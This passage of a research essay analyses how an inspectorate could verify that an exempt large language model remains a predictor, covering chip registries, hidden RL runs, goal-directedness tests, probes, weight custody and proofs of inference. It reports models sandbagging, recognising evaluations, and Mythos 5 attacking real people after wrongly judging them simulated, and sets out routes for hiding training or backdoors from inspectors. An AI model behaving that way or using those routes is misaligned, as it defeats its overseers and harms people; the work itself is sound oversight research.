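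Rahman rates the countermeasures more cautiously. A registry with location checks is rated "high" against companies and other private groups but only "medium" against states, and short-notice inspections are rated "medium" against both. Monitoring internet traffic is rated "very low" because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes are unremarkable. Purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars should be easy to detect when a private company in a market economy makes them.

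All of this assumes a single developer that owns the sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan treat decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute the computing power, as a separate case. Such a run would leave the inspectorate with no single owner to question and no obvious way to shut it down.

### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

Rahman studied pretraining because it is the hardest stage to distribute, and notes that RL is easier to distribute. An evader who starts from an existing model avoids most of the cost in the table, and most of the purchases, buildings and staff that would reveal the operation.

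At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the draft treaty's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in six months, and their owner wouldn't have to register them. At a tenth of that utilisation, which may be more realistic for RL, reaching the ceiling would take five years, or one year with five such clusters. Five clusters of this size are far too few to expect a registry or a satellite to find them.

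The memory limit offers some protection against undeclared training. Ordinary training takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so updating all 2 trillion weights of the exempt model would take about 32 terabytes, the combined memory of 25 unregistered clusters. Splitting one model across clusters with slow connections is also inefficient. But a developer can use much less memory by training a small add-on or starting from a smaller model. The best models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett.

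### How accurate the registry would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, that the registry should contain 10 million H100-equivalents. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3×10^22 FLOP in a year. The table shows how many chips a hidden developer would need at a single site to finish each kind of run within a year, assuming that RL is a tenth as efficient. The two RL rows are only reference points, because how much RL it takes to turn a predictor into a useful agent is a separate question.

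| Hidden run | H100s needed | Share of the registry | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the exempt run, 5×10^26 FLOP | 40,000 | 0.4% | 56 megawatts |
| Large RL run, 10^25 FLOP | 8,000 | 0.08% | 11 megawatts |
| RL run at the draft treaty's ceiling, 10^23 FLOP | 80 | 0.0008% | 0.1 megawatts |

The registry would have to be more than 99.6% complete to rule out a second run as large as the exempt one. That would be hard to achieve, since the chips in the March smuggling case alone could amount to 0.6%. But satellite images and grid data could reveal a 56-megawatt site, and 40,000 chips scattered among many owners are much less useful than the same number in one place. With a good registry and a serious intelligence effort, the inspectorate could probably be fairly confident that no such run was under way.

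A chip registry can't rule out the smallest undeclared RL run, because an error of one chip in 125,000 would be enough to hide it, and no plausible registry is that accurate. The inspectorate therefore has to rely on keeping the exempt model's weights from evaders, which doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

The required accuracy also rises over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. At the threefold rate, matching today's exempt model would take 4,400 chips after two years instead of 40,000. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take fewer than 700 after one year. For this reason, MIRI's proposed regime would restrict research into more efficient training. An exemption makes that restriction harder to maintain, because developers of large predictors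 would want to improve their pretraining methods, and a hidden run could use the same improvements.

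## Testing whether the finished model is an agent

A short stage of RL can go undetected by both the ledger and the chip registry, but its effects remain in the finished weights, so an inspectorate could also test the model itself. This is hard because a good predictor and an agent have a lot in common. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. Developers and customers add the affordances at deployment, and intelligence is the reason for building a large predictor. A test of the weights therefore has to isolate goal-directedness.

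Agent-like text doesn't show that a model has goals, since an honest predictor will also continue a salesman's email with a sales pitch. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting what an agent will do from choosing outputs to bring about a result, but either process can produce the same sentence. The absence of agent-like text is also weak evidence that a model has no goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that goals no designer specified may not be detectable in a system's stated outputs. A model could forecast accurately on nearly every subject and bias its answers only on the few that mattered to its goal.

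### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which assuming a goal improves on random guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

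Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $U$ scores the outcomes under the supposed goal, and $D$ is a decision with $n_D$ options. $\pi'$ is a model of how something pursuing the goal would behave. Each level of competence has one such model, which is as random as that level allows. The formula uses the model that best predicts the actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of its behaviour also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log-probability it gives the mouse's moves is −0.50. A coin flip would get −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is equally unlikely to do that by accident.

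The score is still 0.19 if the mouse is replaced with a model that has only learned to predict it. The model assigns an 80% probability to the side with the cheese, and ordinary software picks each move by sampling from that prediction. MEG depends only on behaviour, so a mouse and a perfect imitation of it get the same score.

The score also depends heavily on which outcome is measured. A system scores zero on outcomes it can't influence, so a weather forecaster scores zero on the weather, however accurate it is. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little, because any deterministic system can look perfectly directed towards its own actions. If the model pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

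MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. Inspectors could therefore find evidence of long-term goals in fairly short tests. The tests should be hard, though. In a small grid world, optimal behaviour scored lower when the goal was easier to reach, since more policies would have reached it by accident. MacDermott and colleagues have computed MEG only in small environments like this, and they warn that computing it in larger ones may be intractable. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a system looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, but they too tested it in toy environments.

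Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure for language models that separates effort from ability:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, even if it did the task badly. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, using a noisy ruler. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose separate tests of how well the model measures show that its towers could average 16.8 cm, but they average 16.2 cm. Its score is then 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

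They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. These models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the results.

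GD's main weakness for an inspectorate is that it measures effort towards a goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues say they didn't assess goals that a model might have acquired in training, which are the goals that would disqualify it from exemption. An agent that makes little effort could also score lower than a predictor that imitates a diligent person.

### What a predictor should score

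Everitt and colleagues and the 2026 study of a navigating agent discussed below tested only models that had been further trained to follow instructions after pretraining. Their work therefore gives an inspectorate no baseline for an honest predictor. Such a model might not get a score, because it would probably often ignore the required format, and Everitt and colleagues dropped models that failed to understand a task.

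The inspectorate could build up a baseline by running the same tests on small predictors that it had trained itself, and later on exempt models whose records had passed inspection. It should give each model the same tasks in several settings:

- factual questions in the format the developer declared;
- transcripts of somebody attempting a task, which the model continues;
- a simple scaffold that asks how likely each action is to succeed and carries out the best one.

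Good results with the scaffold would show only that the model predicts well, since the scaffold makes the choices. It would be much more suspicious if the model tried to steer the user when answering factual questions, because answering them doesn't require an agent.

Transcripts allow a sharper comparison, because a model that only predicts text should reproduce failures about as often as they occur in comparable text. In the earlier example of three patches for a bug, the model chose the correct patch 20% of the time before training on successes and 76% after three rounds of it. If people solved a set of archived problems 20% of the time, inspectors could have the exempt model continue 400 of their unfinished attempts. About 80 should succeed, give or take 16. If 120 succeed, something has pushed the model towards success, and the developer should have to explain it. The cause may be innocent;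 for instance, the prompts may have resembled text by experts. A normal result wouldn't rule out RL, because further ordinary pretraining after an RL stage could bring the rate back down.

Inspectors could also check whether the same goal persists when the context changes. A predictor that imitates people should pursue a buyer's aims in a buyer's email and a seller's aims in a seller's. A model with a goal of its own might write both emails to serve that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this sort on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance.

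Adding a useless key to the grid did change the model's behaviour. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and the key was on one of them, the model picked it up 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So a habit learned from text can draw a model to the same object repeatedly, which looks like pursuing a goal. Inspectors who found a persistent preference would still have to work out where it came from.

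The natural test for a system that gives probabilities, such as Scientist AI, is whether its errors consistently favor one direction. Inspectors could compare its forecasts with what happened, and ask pairs of questions that differ only in who benefits. This would reveal a broad bias but probably not a rare one. If the model distorted one answer in 10,000, inspectors would need to ask about 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of getting at least one distorted answer, and they would have to know the right answer to recognize it.

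### When the model recognises the test

Behavioural tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. This assumption fails, for example, when a model sandbags, meaning that it performs worse than it could. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game. Tests for goals have to establish what a model would do given the opportunity, which AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

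Current models often detect that they are being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026, as reported by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

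A model can notice a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for a link between awareness and behaviour in its audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because an inspectorate can't correct a test result for an effect that nobody has measured.

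Developers trained all these models to act as agents, so a real predictor might be quite different. But the tests have to catch a developer who passes off an agent as a predictor, and that developer would be submitting a model much like these.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as a simulation. An inspectorate should treat signs of goal-directedness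 the same way, and shouldn't grant an exemption just because a model passed.

### Comparing the weights with a committed checkpoint

The most reliable test of the finished model is to compare hashes, which doesn't require running the model. If the developer committed to a hash of the final checkpoint when the training run ended, inspectors can hash the weights now in use and check that the two match. Reading the running example's 4 terabytes of weights at a gigabyte per second would take a little over an hour.

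The hashes will also differ for some innocent reasons. Developers often convert weights to a more compact number format before serving a model to customers. The developer should declare the conversion program, so that the trusted cluster can run it on the committed checkpoint and check whether the output matches the deployed file. If it doesn't, someone has changed the weights in an undeclared way, which breaks the exemption's rule whatever the purpose.

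To find out what kind of training changed a model, inspectors could subtract its earlier weights from its later ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning (RL) changed only 5 to 30% of a model's weights and left the rest practically untouched. The changed weights were scattered through nearly every part of the network. The researchers attribute the small share of changed weights mainly to training on text close to what the model already tends to write. If that is right, training a model on its own filtered successes might leave a similar pattern, which would suit a rule that treats such training the same as RL.

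The pattern is of limited use for detection. Inspectors can look for it only if they have a genuine copy of the weights from just before the suspected training to subtract from the finished weights, and a hash comparison of the two would already have exposed the change. The pattern could still help them judge a developer's excuse, for example that a faulty conversion program had altered the file. It would be of little use for an RL stage in the middle of the declared run. With a checkpoint every six hours, a 42-minute stage would share its interval with more than five hours of predictive training, which would probably blur the pattern.

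### Searching the activations

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. Researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for a map and a plan inside GPT-OSS-20B as it crossed the grid. The results were mixed:

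| What the probe had to recover | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each square, on the best grid size | 75.7% | not given |
| Next move, before the model reasons | 41.5% | 25% |
| Next move, after the model reasons | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | 0.1% |

The map decoded from the activations was blurry, with several squares near the goal labelled as the goal. Still, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. In those cases the model was apparently heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. A purely behavioural test could count such moves as a lack of goal-directedness. Probes can correct this error, which would otherwise favour a dishonest developer.

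However, a model can contain a map or plan without being an agent. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. They also cite evidence that language models select later words before generating the words in between. A model has to represent chess players' plans to predict their moves. Inspectors would need to show that a plan belongs to the model and not to someone the model is predicting, and none of this work provides a probe for that.

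A representation of expected reward would be stronger evidence, because predicting fixed text does not obviously require a model to score its own outputs. But a good predictor also has to represent what other people and systems find rewarding, so an inspector would have to show that the representation controls the model's own choices, for example by altering it and watching the behaviour change. Arghal and colleagues tried this with a model's representations of the positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves changed only when they altered the activations in all layers at once, so they leave the causal link as an open problem.

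They also knew the goal in advance and could label thousands of examples with the right answer. An inspectorate searching for an unknown goal in a model with 100 times as many weights would have no such labels.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has become a practical part of audits in 2026. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. An auditor who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed all of those cases. The audit of Mythos 5.2 also examined whether the suspicion affected a choice. Both results depend on the tools' readings, though, and their accuracy can't be measured because there is no independent record of what the model suspected. An inspectorate could reasonably use them to decide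 which behaviour to examine more closely, but not to certify that a model has no goals.

Even with better tools, some hidden behaviours may remain undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a trainer can give certain simple kinds of network a hidden behaviour that no efficient examination of the finished model can detect.

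### Auditing with the training record

That result is about what an auditor can learn from a model after somebody untrustworthy has trained it. For those simple networks, the trainer plants the behaviour by tampering with the random numbers used to build the model, which an auditor with the training record can check. Choi and colleagues' data-derived seed would also stop the developer from freely choosing starting weights with a hidden property. A developer could still plant a behaviour through the data, but the evidence would then be in files that inspectors can search.

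The record also makes the behavioural tests more useful, because it supplies earlier versions of the same model for comparison. The declared run leaves about 580 checkpoints, each with a committed hash. As the model gets better at prediction, its success on multi-step tasks should usually improve gradually. A sudden jump with no matching improvement in prediction would narrow the search to one six-hour interval.

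Finding the jump would take little compute. If the tests consist of 10,000 tasks of 10,000 tokens each, they take about 4×10^20 FLOP per checkpoint, or a little over an hour on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. Inspectors could repeatedly halve the run, as in the search for a disputed step, and keep the half with the larger jump until they reach a single interval after about ten rounds. Re-running that interval would take the same cluster 25 days, so it is well worth using the tests to choose it first.

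Looking for a jump in ability works only if the forbidden training was concentrated in one part of the training run and its effects lasted. If agent transcripts were spread evenly through all 42 trillion tokens, there would be no jump. Some abilities also appear suddenly in ordinary training, so a jump is a reason to re-run that part of the training but doesn't prove a violation.

Testing the model can help inspectors find agent transcripts that the developer declared as web text, which would pass every re-run of the training. If the model completed certain kinds of task far more often than people do in archived text, inspectors could search the dataset for documents about those tasks. That should be much faster than reading 200,000 random passages to find a single transcript.

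## Preventing and detecting conversion of the model into an agent

A model that passes every test can still become an agent if somebody trains it further. How closely the inspectorate has to guard the model depends on how much training that would take.

### The cost of a conversion

The conversions with published costs turned pretrained models into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model needs a scaffold and practice at longer tasks to become a good agent, but developers train reasoning models and agents with much the same methods.

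The best-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training a first model by RL took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Training R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which the exempt cluster could supply in an hour and a half.

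Fine-tuning alone can take far less compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a stronger model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 7 chip-hours, and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 27% to 50%. But the model had already been trained to follow instructions, so a pure predictor might need more fine-tuning.

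More recent figures fall between these two. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 17,205 chip-hours of fine-tuning and 763 chip-hours of RL for the released version, not counting tests and discarded runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes RL runs of 3,500 to 16,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion weights.

Converting the exempt model would take more compute per token because it uses all 2 trillion of its weights for each token, 54 times as many as the roughly 37 billion that R1 uses. The last column of the table adjusts for this, assuming the same number of tokens and the same utilisation.

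| Training | Weights used per token | Reported chip-hours | Chip-hours on the exempt model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples | 32 billion | 7 | 430 |
| RL on mathematics | 8 billion | 16,000 | 4 million |
| R1, including its data | 37 billion | 147,000 | 8 million |

A 6% error in the ledger left about 21 million chip-hours unexplained. That is enough to repeat R1's training twice on a model as large as the exempt one. Training on the thousand examples would use only 0.002% of those hours.

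A model that can work on a task for days seems to need much more RL. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains in capability to growing RL compute. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the software company Cursor disclosed that it had used more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the underlying model. This report is second-hand and comes from a vendor's blog, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that this much RL may be necessary because RL lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before, however much computation it used while answering.

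If the exempt model needed as much compute for RL as for pretraining, a conversion would take 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% utilisation for RL, so the 21 million unexplained chip-hours would supply at most 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or 3% of the compute needed. Inspectors could therefore use the ledger to rule out an RL programme on the scale of a leading lab's, but not one on the scale of R1's. To prevent a programme of that smaller size, the inspectorate has to control who can train the weights.

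### Better answers without training

Some of the benefit of RL is available without changing the weights at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only the way software draws text from a model. Ordinary sampling produces a text $x$ with the probability $p(x)$ that the model gives it. Their sampler aims for

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 4$, which strongly favours texts that were already likely. Computing this for every possible text would be hopeless, so the software approximates it. It writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and tends to keep whichever version has the higher probability. It makes ten such attempts for each block of 192 tokens.

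On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the new sampler, and 78.5% after RL on similar problems. Low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that favours likely tokens one at a time, accounted for most of the improvement, reaching 69.0% alone. On programming problems, which the RL training hadn't covered, the new sampler solved 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the RL model. The new sampler generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

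These were small models writing answers of about 680 tokens, a much smaller task than running a project. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) compares a newer method with four other training-free samplers, but it uses the same three models.

The method can also make a model worse. In the earlier example of three patches for a bug, the model picked A, the only patch that passes the tests, with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 2% for A, 87% for B and 11% for C, whereas three rounds of training on successes raised A to 76%. So a sampler helps when the right answer is already the most likely one. RL can also build on rare successes, and pretrained models now have many of these. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) names two recent pretrained models that can solve difficult tasks without being shown examples, even if only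 infrequently.

A sampler leaves no trace in the weights or the training records, so the inspectorate can control it only by approving the software that serves the model as well as the model.

### Does better pretraining make conversion cheaper?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of the company's pretraining loss over time. The evaluator METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

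A model with a lower loss probably needs less RL to become an agent, because a model learns little from RL on a task until it occasionally succeeds. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about one attempt out of 169. At 97%, it succeeds in about one out of 21, so the developer needs about an eighth as many rollouts for each success. However, a lower average loss may not improve the steps that matter, and this arithmetic doesn't replace measuring how much RL it takes to convert models with different losses.

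Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that further training alone could plausibly turn one into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. They are assessing Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to lower perplexity, a measure that falls as the loss falls, below a common limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A predictor exemption would do nearly the reverse, letting developers keep lowering the loss and forbidding only the later training, which would become steadily cheaper to do in secret.

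### Custody and permission

The developer needs the weights to serve the model, so the inspectorate can't lock them away, but it could hold part of the key that decrypts them. When the training run ends, the trusted cluster would encrypt the final checkpoint so that decrypting it requires the consent of both the developer and the inspectorate. Chips would receive the key only after attesting that they are running an approved serving program, and a register would list every copy of the weights.

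The other checkpoints need the same protection. The run leaves about 580 of them, or 2,300 terabytes in total, and one from the last week of training would be nearly as useful to an evader as the final model. Deleting them would be safer but would destroy evidence, so the inspectorate should keep them at least until it finishes auditing the run.

Outsiders may try to steal the weights too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways of doing this, including bribery and physical break-ins. The reason for giving the inspectorate a share of the key is that the owner may also want to misuse the weights, a risk that ordinary security overlooks because it assumes the owner wants to keep thieves out.

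Under the model clause, any further training requires a new declaration, and the inspectorate can enforce this through the key arrangement. The approved serving program should contain no code for computing gradients. The developer also couldn't offer customers fine-tuning, which many AI companies sell, unless each job met the same conditions as the original run.

A small add-on can also change the model's behaviour without changing the main weights, so the hash of the main file would still match. The inspectorate therefore has to approve every file that contributes to an answer.

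### Limits on data leaving the site

A gateway that limits outgoing data makes the weights harder to smuggle out. Cankaya and colleagues estimated a leak of 0.1 bits per token for 200,000 serving chips. At that rate, someone could extract the exempt model's 4 terabytes in about nine days. If making answers exactly repeatable reduced the leak to 0.001 bits per token, extraction would take two and a half years. The total leak is proportional to the number of tokens served, so a small service is easier to guard.

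Such limits protect against theft, but they don't stop the developer from converting the model on site. Restricting what comes in wouldn't help much either, because a thousand worked examples take up a few tens of megabytes at most, and an employee could carry them in on almost any device.

### Weights that resist fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to make weights that are hard to retrain. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on a forbidden subject, then adjusted the starting weights so that the attack would fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat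 both.

A safeguard of this kind would also break the model clause, because its loss rewards resistance to an attack instead of prediction.

Leaving material out of the pretraining data is compatible with the clause and has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models substantially resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Training the exempt model on that many tokens would take the cluster about 90 seconds, so a determined developer would need very little computing time to test even this resistance to its limit.

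Facts about pathogens are probably also easier to withhold from a model than the ability to pursue a goal. The exemption already requires developers to screen agents' transcripts out of the training data, which may make conversion somewhat harder. But no filter could remove the model's knowledge of how people plan and carry out tasks without ruining its predictions.

### Publishing the weights

None of these safeguards works once the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy and retrain them without a declaration, and nobody can recall the copies. The inspectorate could still check how the published model was made, but not whether someone had trained it further, because it wouldn't know who had it. An exemption that requires continuing verification therefore has to forbid publishing the weights.

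The model's size gives some protection, since few private owners have enough memory to update all its weights. But a well-funded company or a state could do it, and would not have to repeat the declared run, which used 350 million chip-hours.

Capable pretrained models are already free to download, so someone who wants an agent doesn't need the exempt model. Guarding the exempt model is worthwhile only to the extent that it is better than those models. It presumably would be, since its training run would be 500 times the size of the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, but its advantage would shrink each time somebody else published a stronger model.

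### Answers as training data

Distillation can also transfer part of the exempt model's ability to another model without anyone accessing the exempt model's weights. The thousand worked examples in *s1* came from a stronger model. Generating such a set would cost $50, at 5,000 tokens per example and the earlier assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

LawZero's restriction of public users to factual questions would make this harder, because the exempt model would no longer write out how a person or an agent would do a task. But a developer could still have a smaller model attempt tasks and ask the exempt model how likely each attempt was to succeed. The restriction would allow questions such as "Will this program pass its tests?" because they are factual. The developer could then use the answers as rewards to train the smaller model into an agent with RL, even though the exempt model remained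 a predictor.

Scoring 1.25 million rollouts takes 1.25 million short answers, which a busy service wouldn't notice unless it looked for large numbers of similar questions from one customer. Identity checks and volume limits would help against a careless buyer, but a careful one could spread the questions over many accounts, so the inspectorate should expect some of this scoring to go undetected by the service. It can still check the buyer's ledger entries for purchased inference, as long as the buyer is a company that has to keep a ledger.

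### Recomputing a sample of answers

A developer who converted the model might serve the converted version as the certified one. To detect this, the inspectorate can recompute a random sample of answers. The serving software saves each request with its random seed and answer, and immediately sends the inspectorate a hash of the record. Later the inspectorate picks some of the hashes, and the trusted cluster runs those requests through the committed checkpoint. The developer has to commit to the answers before it learns which ones the inspectorate will check, because otherwise it could use the certified model for those alone. If the converted model had answered 1% of requests, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of its answers.

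Recomputation can reveal very small changes to the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's raw scores for every possible next token as a fingerprint. In the paper's tests, running the same model on the same chips under different conditions changed the fingerprint by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale. One step of fine-tuning on one example changed it by at least 471 for one model and 1,090 for another. These models had 1 billion and 3 billion weights, so the inspectorate would have to measure new thresholds for a model with 2 trillion. The developer would also have to record the scores, since the visible text often stays the same after a small change.

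Pal and colleagues' protocol hides its test tokens in an encrypted prompt so the provider can't recognise a test and answer it with a different model. The protocol assumes that the weights are public. If they are secret, the trusted cluster could compute the expected fingerprints from the committed checkpoint.

Attestation by the serving chips would be quicker than recomputation, but Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, gives reasons not to rely on it alone. Kang's group audited six systems that run models on protected hardware and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases the check passed even though the model was the wrong one, or without evidence that the CPU and the AI chip had taken part in the same computation.

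### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without the weights leaving the developer. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as one possible tool for verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. One use listed in Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) is that regulators could require companies to serve only approved models. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which would also expose an insider who tampered with the model.

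The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-weight model, this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider can then produce a proof for each request that the committed model gave the answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100, with proofs of about 19 megabytes that take 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

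This is a large advance. Earlier in 2026, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 86 tokens per minute with a version of Gemma 3 that has only 270 million weights, although it used ordinary processors and proved whole generated answers. Xia and colleagues also list a company's report of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100.

Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much computation on AI chips as producing it. If 10,000 chips served the exempt model, proving all its answers would need at least 720,000 more chips. The inspectorate would have to demand proofs for only a random sample of answers, again choosing the sample only after the developer had committed to the answers.

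The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than an agent or even a long conversation needs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that the prototype covers only greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, and that each proof in the tests checked one token. Such a proof is less informative than it might seem, because a converted model will often pick the same token as the original.

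Suppose the two models agree on 90% of tokens and the converted one produces 1% of the answers. A randomly chosen token then has a 0.1% chance of revealing the substitution, so the inspectorate needs about 3,000 proofs for a 95% chance of finding it. *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, puts FlashProve's speed at 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight in use. At that rate, one proof for the exempt model with a full context would take an H100 about 19 minutes, and 3,000 proofs would take just under 1,000 chip-hours. An exempt developer could easily supply that, provided the method works on a model that uses more than 100 times as many weights per token as Maverick.

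FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol with computer-checked security proofs, and running code. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match, so the inspectorate would have to examine the code before relying on it.

FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, so an honest provider's real answer may differ from the one it can prove. Song proposes proving random pieces of the computation as the chips performed it, within a tolerance for rounding. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also checks random pieces, and cuts the proving time for a 7-billion-weight model from minutes to milliseconds.

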